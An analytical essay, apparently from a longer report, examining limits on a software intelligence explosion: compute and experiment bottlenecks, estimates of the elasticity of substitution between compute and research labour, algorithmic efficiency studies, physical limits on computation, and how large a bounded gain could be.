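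Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code its engineers add per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Line counts are a poor measure of the code's value, because AI may write longer programs than people would, and much of the code in a laboratory doesn't affect how good the next model is.

Anthropic also measured something closer to research ability by comparing the decisions its AI and its human researchers made during AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing good next steps is an important part of research, but the comparison doesn't measure how much sooner a project would succeed with better choices.

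In the company's tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-5.5, the models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but often failed at complex debugging. If a project needs both, the debugging may determine how long it takes.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The increase suggests that OpenAI's researchers find the AI very useful, but it measures an input to research rather than its results. If AI labour grew this fast and growth in software efficiency did not speed up, the new estimate of r would be lower than the old one.

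To calculate the strength of the feedback directly, Cunningham and colleagues would need to know what share of each laboratory's research budget goes to AI labour and how much more research the same team does with a slightly better model. They found almost no public data on the budget share, and they propose a randomized trial to measure the gain from a better model.

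## Compute, experiments and other inputs from outside the loop

A randomized trial could measure how much more research a team does with a better AI model, but the result would depend on how many computers the team had. Researchers test most of their ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips, electricity and time that a program cannot produce by thinking. As AI labour becomes abundant, experiments may become the scarce input, and adding more AI labour would then make little difference.

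Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of computing power, or "compute", one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any more hardware. The shortage might permanently limit self-improvement, or only delay it until AI can obtain more chips and run more laboratories.

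### The part of the work that stays slow

Thorstad's point that one slow component can hold back a whole process is an application of Amdahl's law from computer architecture. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

Suppose researchers spend 90 days of a 100-day project thinking and writing code, and the other 10 waiting for a model to train. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, making it about 5.3 times as fast. If AI does that work a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI did it instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the gain can never be more than tenfold.

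This limits the speed of research but not what it can eventually achieve. A laboratory that worked ten times as fast could still go on making discoveries forever. Shortening the slow part also raises the limit, so cutting the training time to 5 days would make the greatest possible speedup twentyfold.

Some slow parts of AI research will probably shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of AI research in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls as the technology improves, so a shortage of human labour would ease over time. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which might not ease in the same way.

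### How far thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can replace the slow part. But researchers can sometimes avoid an experiment by thinking harder about it. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the amount of research per year, K is compute for experiments, L is labour (human and AI), and α is the weight on compute. The number ρ determines how easily labour and compute replace each other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing laboratory will use about 5% more compute per unit of labour if σ is 0.5, and about 21% more if σ is 2.

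Now hold compute at 1 and let labour grow. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and Y can never exceed α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), the amount of research grows as follows:

| σ | ρ | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9-fold | 5.6-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10-fold | 24-fold | 32-fold |
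| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18-fold | 109-fold | 1,024-fold |
| 1 | 0 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | no cap |

Amdahl's law is the case where σ = 0.5. The formula then becomes 1/(α/K + (1 − α)/L), whose denominator adds the time each part of the work takes. A weight of 0.1 on compute gives the tenfold cap from the example. The caps depend heavily on the weights as well as on σ. At σ = 0.83, lowering the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the cap from 32-fold to 100,000-fold.

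There is no cap if σ is 1 or more. But if σ is above 1, the formula implies that enough labour could do research with no compute. This cannot be literally true, especially when the labour consists of AI systems that themselves run on chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when AI that can replace human researchers would produce explosive growth on fixed hardware. The answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. If σ is above 1, the returns to research need only be high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is exactly 1, the returns have to be higher, because extra labour raises research output less than proportionally. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers could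 then cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Even with σ below 1, software efficiency need not have a ceiling. If research effort has reached its cap, and each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that a given effort produces, efficiency rises by the same amount every year. It therefore never accelerates, but it eventually passes any given level.

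### Evidence from four laboratories

Estimates of σ from other industries are mostly below 1. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. With equal weights, that would cap the gain at about fivefold, though manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate for AI laboratories. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated each company's headcount, wages and compute use, along with the rental price of chips. They then calculated how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

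Their estimate of σ depended on what they counted as an input. When the inputs were staff and compute, σ was 2.58, so each could easily substitute for the other. When they replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the number of experiments also increases.

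A simplified example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. It seems to have switched heavily to the cheaper input, and σ measured in compute is 2, because 100 is 10 squared. But suppose training the largest models now also takes 100 times as much compute. An experiment that uses 1% of that compute then costs ten times as much as before, and the laboratory still runs as many per researcher. Measured in experiments, σ is zero, because the laboratory did not cut back when the price rose.

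The second estimate rests on a particularly weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

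The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, and with equal weights the lower value would cap the gain at about 300-fold. The estimate also changed when they adjusted for the size of the largest models, which should not have happened if compute were the right input to count.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

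### Doing more with the same computers

Forethought mainly replies that researchers need experiments rather than compute, and that an experiment can use less compute. With abundant AI labour, a laboratory could design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. More efficient algorithms would also let it run more experiments of a given kind on the same chips. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has already found algorithms that cut the time to train a language model by 1%.

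More efficient algorithms help less if experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. Suppose an algorithm halves the compute needed to reach any level of ability. If a lab uses the saving to train a more capable model with the same total compute, an experiment at 1% of that scale still needs as much compute as before.

Forethought answers that the number of experiments near the frontier has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute. It argues that if such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. This argument, however, compares the largest runs with the whole world's compute. One commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a repost of the piece, points out that a single company could have kept running the same number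 of experiments near its own frontier by spending more.

Another commenter objects that, under the formula, even billions of superintelligent assistants could make a laboratory with today's computers and a single slow researcher only a few times as fast. Existing laboratories are already far faster than that. The piece's author, Tom Davidson, replies that labour would be so scarce in this laboratory that the formula would need different weights.

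Davidson finds a related point about history more persuasive. The commenter estimates that over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100 million-fold, while human labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ were low, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, but laboratories still wanted more compute. He agrees that this makes a low σ less likely if the input is compute, but thinks it is weaker evidence if the input is the number of experiments near the frontier, which has grown far less.

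Davidson's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, so compute would hold back progress only after a large acceleration. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Both estimates are personal judgements, based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

### Whether better algorithms need more computers

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and nobody has to train a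 whole model to test them.

These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. The compute required for the innovations that needed a substantial amount has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Still, the figures suggest that a laboratory with fixed compute could go on making many discoveries.

How much those discoveries help may depend on compute. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

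Gundlach and colleagues also removed later improvements from a small Transformer, one at a time and then together. Most of these improvements had less than doubled its efficiency. Together, the tested changes, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, produced less than a tenfold gain at small scale. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

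They attribute most of the difference to model size. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better way of dividing compute between larger models and more text, both of which help more as compute increases. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long, and it is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have done at larger sizes. They also did not test changes in data or anything introduced after 2023.

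*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In its tests, improvements that depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while other improvements helped models of every size. The scale-dependent improvements have tended to matter most.

If this pattern continues, fixed compute limits self-improvement. A laboratory with fixed compute would gain less from its best algorithms, and it might fail to recognize them because they would look unimpressive in small experiments. Measurements of past progress would then overstate how much an AI could improve on fixed hardware.

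Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals compute times the quality of the algorithm, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With compute at 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further has no effect. Capability therefore has a ceiling on fixed hardware, but doubling the compute quadruples that ceiling.

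They offer another explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed supply of compute, they would have looked for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. A self-improving AI could do the same. Past progress therefore does not show how much better software could become on fixed hardware.

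### Intelligence and its environment

The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader version of the bottleneck argument in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and the problems at hand, as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive for long on the sea floor. Most of what people can do also depends on language, books and tools that earlier generations left them. He concludes that improving only the brain would soon bring little benefit.

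Yudkowsky replied the same year, in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*, that better brains can make an enormous difference in the same environment. A chimpanzee that grows up among people does not learn to do science. People have also mastered environments very different from the one they evolved in, and have even travelled to the Moon. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, took only days of playing against itself to surpass what people had learned about Go over many centuries.

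The Go example supports part of Chollet's case too. The program could play millions of games because simulating Go perfectly takes little computing power. No one can simulate most of chemistry or medicine that well. In the discussion of Davidson's piece, one commenter predicts that AI systems after a software explosion might think very fast and learn quickly, but start out no better than human novices in fields with little data. Davidson replies that if they needed less experience than people, they could soon catch up.

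Chollet's argument does not establish a permanent ceiling, because intelligent beings change their environment. People built the libraries and laboratories that their abilities now depend on, and an AI could build more of them. Building them would take time and materials, so the argument is much stronger against a sudden intelligence explosion inside one computer than against improvement over decades.

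### Trade and friction

Hall gives an economic reason for a self-improving AI to depend on the rest of the world. It might gain more by trading with specialists than by improving itself. Suppose an AI could make itself 1% faster by spending a month on its own chip design, or earn enough in that month to buy chips that make it 5% faster. It would do better to work for others and buy the chips.

The AI's progress would then depend on how fast the chip industry improved. This would tie the AI to the pace of the wider economy without setting a limit on its abilities. If it became better than the specialists at their own work, it would have less reason to buy from them.

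In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in 2026 in his newsletter, Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development. But based on the daily work of building models, he expects friction to use up much of the gain.

Some of the friction comes from limits on the kind of research that AI can automate. AI agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the last stage of training a model comes from gaining the final 1–3% of performance without damaging its other abilities.

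Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents and something from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. People decide which projects get expensive compute, and Lambert doubts they will hand over billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone.

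Much of this friction depends on human supervision, so it could ease if AI systems learned to choose tasks, coordinate other agents and judge results. The similarity between agents would remain a problem until someone built more varied ones. Lambert predicts only that this era will last a few years and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Linear progress would be slower than an explosion but still open-ended.

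### Chips and laboratories inside the loop

The caps in the production function apply only while compute stays fixed. If compute and labour both grow a thousandfold, so does the amount of research, whatever the value of σ. But if research depends on experiments near the frontier, a laboratory has to use some of the new chips to run more experiments, not just to train larger models.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, treat software as one of three feedback loops. AI could also design better chips and help build more of them. A system that included chip factories and power stations could therefore keep increasing its own supply of compute. It could also run laboratories, so it would not be limited to what a closed loop can learn about the world.

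Part of this wider loop already exists, because AI companies use their revenue to buy chips. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the effects of the software loop and the economic loops add together, so progress could keep accelerating even if neither was strong enough alone. But they expect the larger economic loops to be slower, and they note that AI companies still rely mainly on investors rather than revenue. The economy may also grow too slowly to keep paying for more compute. By one count they cite, local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

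More chips and laboratories do not shorten every experiment. If each experiment takes a week and researchers need its result to design the next, they can run only 52 a year, however many computers they have. They could still learn more from each experiment by measuring more things at once or testing many variations side by side. The wait would limit how quickly the system learned from the world, but it could keep learning this way for as long as it had the resources.

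## How large a bounded gain could be

Even if a shortage of chips, experiments or ideas eventually stops self-improvement, AI may by then be far more capable than it is today. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* compares AI progress with bacteria, which grow exponentially until they reach the side of the petri dish. All exponential growth does eventually meet some constraint, and at best it levels off in an S-shaped curve, but it can go a long way first. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes can turn one cell into a billion in ten hours before the dish stops them.

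### Where the limit lies

*What are the limits of superintelligence?* also predicts that self-improvement will level off because computing power is finite. A commenter replies that the post argues fairly convincingly that limits exist, but gives no strong reason to believe anything about how far or how fast an AI could improve before reaching them.

Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite growth, but thinks that speed and intelligence might both rise towards the physical limits, and that human brains are probably nowhere near them. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible intelligence. A commenter on the economics site Econlib adds that human intelligence varies with brain size and with the number of neurons devoted to a task. A brain with ten times as many neurons would be far outside the human range, so the limit on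 intelligence is probably outside it too.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the components of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at two billion cycles a second. Signals travel along nerves at up to 120 metres a second, and light in a cable is more than a million times as fast. He infers that machines have far more potential than brains. However, faster components produce a faster thinker only if someone knows how to build a mind from them.

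In Yudkowsky's scenario for an intelligence explosion, the easy improvements run out, but by then the AI can predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build tiny factories and then faster processors. In this scenario, a bounded gain in software is enough for the AI to get new hardware, which raises the limit on its further improvement.

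Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) are the most explicit about size, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They count a rise from human level to 100 or 1,000 times human level as an explosion, and say that no analysis could yet reach sensible conclusions about a millionfold rise. If the whole factor of 1,000 were speed, they write, an AI could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. (Einstein took about nine years, which would be a little over three days at 1,000 times the speed.) They would still call the rise an explosion if it took a century, because the world would be very different for the rest of history.

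This reply supports a forecast of an intelligence explosion only if three claims are all true: the ceiling is far above present systems, self-improvement gets a good part of the way there in time to matter, and the extra ability has large effects in the world. Someone who treats the claims as independent and gives each a 70% chance should give all three together only about 34%.

### What physics allows

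In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) compare this limit with current chips in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* A basic arithmetic operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases at least 8. They assume 10 to cover some intermediate steps, which puts the limit at 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They estimate that today's chips perform about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Only about a 200-fold improvement seems possible with the present kind of chip.

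Ten erasures per operation is optimistic for an ordinary design. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has roughly 300 logic gates, and if each gate erased one bit, the room for improvement would shrink to about 100,000-fold. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run backwards, could in principle do better.

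Other limits concern speed, and they are much further away. Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits a second. In 2000 Seth Lloyd reached a similar figure, about 5 × 10^50 elementary operations a second, using the quantum-mechanical rule that a system with more energy can change state faster. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, so both bounds are some 35 orders of magnitude higher. But a computer running at Lloyd's limit would have to convert its whole mass into energy and would run at about a billion degrees. The bounds show little more than that physics does not put a ceiling just above today's machines.

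The speed of light is a more practical constraint. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond. A machine that worked like a brain but ran a thousand times as fast would exchange them about once a microsecond, and light travels 300 metres in that time. Loosemore and Goertzel are therefore right that the speed of light would not prevent a thousandfold speedup. At a millionfold speedup, light would travel only 30 centimetres between signals, so signals would take too long to cross a larger machine.

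Better chips and more energy would both allow more computation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could also increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy. Capturing all of the sun's output would multiply that by another billion.

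All of these figures describe computation, and a computer with bad software could reach any of them without doing anything intelligent.

### How much better software could get

A system that improves only its own software is limited in how far it can raise its effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten trillion.

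They use a person as the benchmark, and estimate that learning over a human lifetime takes about 10^24 operations, which is what a brain would do in 30 years at 10^15 operations a second. They compare this with a guess at GPT-6, which would take 10^29 operations to train if training computation grew by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of its operations is about as useful as one of a brain's, GPT-6 would be 100,000 times less efficient at learning than a person, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

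They then ask how much a person's learning could be improved, and add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for reasons of two kinds:

- **Data.** A brain gets little training for its size, people spend only a small part of their time on focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little.
- **Algorithms.** Brains have to grow, stay alive and fit in a skull, and people can share what they know only through language. People also differ greatly in ability, and evolution found the design by blind search.

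The total is between 9 and 17 orders of magnitude, with 13 in the middle.

The saving from cutting out everything except study is one of the easier factors to bound. Someone who studied for four hours a day for 15 years would spend about an eighth of the waking hours of a 30-year life on it. Cutting out the rest would therefore save at most a factor of eight, less than one order of magnitude, even if the rest taught the person nothing useful. Most of the 4 to 12 orders of magnitude has to come from better data and better algorithms, and nobody has measured either factor.

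The estimates came mainly from interviews. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later Forethought study, its author says he asked various people how software could become more efficient than the brain and how large they guessed the gains would be, then had others review the results. He added one source of improvement at a reviewer's suggestion, and he calls these estimates especially speculative.

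One way to check the total is to ask what it would mean for training a model as capable as the imagined GPT-6.

| Improvement in software | Operations needed | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 orders of magnitude | 10^20 | about 28 hours |
| 13 orders of magnitude | 10^16 | 10 seconds |
| 17 orders of magnitude | 10^12 | a thousandth of a second |

The last row is very hard to believe. Mahoney estimated that a person learns about a billion bits, so the program would have only about 1,000 operations to find and store each one. Even ten seconds seems extraordinary. The gains could still be this large for much more capable models, because some algorithms save more at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. But then nobody could use all 13 orders of magnitude to reduce the computation needed for human-level AI.

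The guess about GPT-6, which OpenAI announced as GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, also looks too high. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, one of the largest models of mid-2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. If the largest training runs have since grown fivefold a year, they now take about 3 × 10^27, roughly a thirtieth of the guess. That figure makes the gap between the model and a person about 3,000-fold and lowers the middle of the range from 13 to about 11.5.

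The human benchmark is uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy considered values from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second for the brain, a range that could move the total by two orders of magnitude in either direction. The benchmark also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years evolution took to find the brain's way of learning. Humans show that such an efficient learner can exist, but AI researchers still have to find one.

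The comparison looks similar in units of energy. The human body runs on about 100 watts, according to *But won't we run out of data*, part of the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Over 30 years, that is about 26 megawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 310,000 megawatt-hours, or about 12,000 times as much. Part of the gap comes from chips rather than software, but the gap still makes a ceiling just above today's efficiency unlikely.

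### How near self-improvement could get

The gain can be large even if a system never reaches the ceiling. If software efficiency can improve by 13 orders of magnitude, achieving a quarter of those orders of magnitude would multiply efficiency by about 1,800.

But a high ceiling does not support a forecast of rapid change if returns are poor, because progress could become too slow to matter long before the ceiling. In the simple growth model, if the first doubling takes three months, a millionfold gain takes less than two years with r = 1.2 and 68 years with r = 0.7. Burtsev's model gives a similar spread for systems that all have the same frontier.

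A system that improves itself in small steps could also get stuck at a design that every small change would make worse, even if much better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this unlikely, because designs can vary in so many ways that at least one small change will usually be an improvement. He adds that a designer can recognize a promising design that is very different from the present one and build it directly, which he calls "hill-leaping". This reply is plausible, but it depends on whether the designer can tell which of the very different designs are promising without building them all.

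*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* suggests that if becoming more intelligent takes a lot of time and computation, an AI might do better to use the intelligence it has or to buy better sensors. Such a system would choose to stop well below its ceiling. This objection is strongest for an AI with a modest goal and a deadline, and weaker for an AI company, because one improvement can serve millions of users.

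Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle. People might decide not to build more capable systems or might prevent others from building them, and the systems might not want successors. Others expect technical obstacles. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that current techniques may stop producing progress before superintelligence, which would give people a respite.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later Forethought study, tries to estimate both how far and how fast AI could improve. Its model combines guesses about how much faster research would go once AI had fully automated it, how quickly returns diminish and how far away the ceiling is. The study runs the model many times, drawing each value from a range. It gives a probability of about 60% that, after full automation, software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less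 than one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

"Progress" here means the combined gains from better software and more chips, at recent rates. If effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain and ten years is a ten-billion-fold gain. So in the study's central expectation, the acceleration ends after achieving only a small part of the improvement assumed to be possible.

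The study's author agrees with a reader that his range for the distance to the ceiling was too narrow, and that a wider one would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. But widening the range at both ends would also make it more likely that the ceiling is close to today's systems, in which case the acceleration would end almost as soon as it began.

Even the dramatic outcomes are slower than some people have predicted. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses "foom" to mean an AI going from one person's ability to a whole civilization's within days or hours. A thousandfold gain over several months would be too slow to count as foom, but it would be an intelligence explosion by Loosemore and Goertzel's standard if ability rose in proportion.

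### People and chimpanzees

The comparison between people and chimpanzees is the usual evidence that a modest difference in ability can have enormous effects. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', and the two species have almost the same genes. Yet Hall points out that there are only roughly 100,000 chimpanzees in the world, and that about as many humans are born every eight hours. Chimpanzees' few simple tools hardly extend their range, while people live all over the planet. If a difference this small had such effects, an AI might not need to be very far above human level to change the world as much again.

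Brain size cannot be the whole explanation. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet they disappeared within about 6,000 years of modern humans arriving in Europe. Hall reports that Neanderthal technology had barely changed for 100,000 years, though he notes that his information on this was already out of date. He concludes that modern humans had crossed a threshold and become able to learn anything.

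If Hall is right about the threshold, the comparison between people and chimpanzees is much less useful for predicting what AI will do. People would already have crossed the threshold, so an AI could not get the same advantage over them by crossing it too. It might be more like a very fast and well-informed person than like a person among chimpanzees.

Others attribute the difference to culture. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were much better at learning from others. On this view, people dominate the planet mainly because each generation adds to what earlier ones learned. People with modern brains lived for some 200,000 years before anyone farmed, so a better brain alone did not produce rapid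 change.

Culture may also be where AI has its greatest advantage. A human expert takes decades to train, and the next generation has to start again. An AI company could copy an expert AI as often as it liked, as Loosemore and Goertzel note, though the copies would all share its blind spots.

The comparison is good evidence that the relation between brains and influence can be very uneven. But it is one case, and it does not show whether another such jump is possible above the human level.

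### What more ability would buy

Some kinds of ability may improve without the ones people care about most. Chalmers imagines a case in which each gain in programming ability leads to further gains, while the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace hardly changes. He expects some connection between these abilities, because a system that is very good at design could design other systems for those purposes. The first system would still need a way to tell whether the others worked, which is harder for diplomacy than for programming.

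Extra intelligence also helps little where outcomes are unpredictable, as with coin tosses and long-range weather forecasts. But a small advantage can matter a lot if it applies many times. A trader or general who wins 55% of encounters has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 independent encounters, and about a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001.

Physical work is a different obstacle, because even an AI that could design drugs instantly would have to wait years for trial results. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better designs raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if each trial took just as long.

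Loosemore and Goertzel argue that slow experiments are unlikely to hold research back soon. They say that laboratories complain about scarce and expensive scientists, not slow experiments, and that it would be a strange coincidence if both limited research at once. But a laboratory that is short of scientists will buy equipment until another dollar spent on equipment does about as much good as another dollar spent on scientists, so both can limit research at once without any coincidence. More scientists would probably find faster ways to experiment, as Loosemore and Goertzel say, but this does not show that a thousandfold gain is possible.

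Yudkowsky describes the opposite possibility in his "fizzle" scenario. Engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it does less interesting work than he did, because scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Millions of such AIs achieve little more than one does, and they aren't worth paying for.

AlphaFold offers a small test of the protein scenario. In 2020 this Google DeepMind program largely solved the prediction of single-protein structures, which Yudkowsky had used as an example of what an AI could do partway through an intelligence explosion. Biologists have found it very useful, but no one has used it to build molecular factories. AlphaFold is a narrow program and cannot plan such a project, so this does not refute the scenario, but it suggests that most of the difficulty lies in the steps after the prediction, many of which need laboratory work.

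Chess illustrates the difference between ability and influence. In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey observes that progress in the best programs has slowed at ratings somewhat above 3,500, while the best people seem unable to get much past 3,000. He guesses that AI in general will hit a limit at some multiple of human ability. A program with a 500-point lead would score about 95% against the best human player, but the lead gives it no influence outside chess.

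The influence a system gains also depends on how capable other systems are. Understanding AI, a newsletter, predicts "a pluralistic and competitive economy" not too different from today's, rather than one AI that takes over the world. If many companies and governments have systems of similar ability, even a very large gain may leave none of them able to dominate the others. But if one of them is a year ahead during a period of rapid progress, its system could be far more capable than the rest.

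A shared gain could still be disruptive. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people would have to deal with new problems, such as the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space, much faster than human institutions were designed to. If a century of technical change happened in ten years, fifty years' worth would happen while a law took five years to pass. This disruption requires a temporary acceleration, but it doesn't depend on improvement stopping at a particular level.

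### Ceilings of ten, a thousand and a million

A forecaster can roughly gauge what a ceiling would mean by converting it into other units. The table assumes that software improves on fixed hardware and stops improving at the stated multiple of today's efficiency.

| Ceiling on software efficiency | Gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Equivalent in recent progress | Increase in research per year |
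|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 15 points | 1 year | 1.8- to 3.2-fold |
| 1,000 times | 45 points | 3 years | 2- to 32-fold |
| 1,000,000 times | 90 points | 6 years | 2- to 1,000-fold |

The second column uses the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and the third assumes that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year. The last column treats the gain as extra AI labour, gives labour and compute equal weight, and assumes that σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is between 0.5 and 1. Any of these relations may fail far outside its measured range. In particular, nobody knows what an AI 90 points above today's best could do.

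With a tenfold ceiling, the gain is slightly smaller than the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8. That would be valuable, but a software intelligence explosion would end almost immediately. Further progress would depend on chips, so factories and power stations would matter more to a forecast than self-improvement.

Even with a thousandfold ceiling, the change could be large, and its size depends mostly on bottlenecks. Laboratories do only about twice as much research as before if experiments are hard to replace, but 32 times as much if they are easier to replace, which could fit three decades of research into a year. A good estimate of how replaceable experiments are (σ) would matter more to anyone making this forecast than learning that the ceiling was 1,000 rather than a million.

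A ceiling of a million would barely affect a forecast for the next few years. The forecast depends on r, the supply of compute and how people respond, and it would be much the same if the ceiling were ten trillion.

Evidence that the ceiling is much lower would greatly change the forecast. It might come from algorithms that stop improving despite a growing research effort, or from AI agents doing research that run out of useful changes early, as METR's agents did after spending a few thousand dollars. Evidence from agents would be more convincing if more capable models ran out at about the same point.
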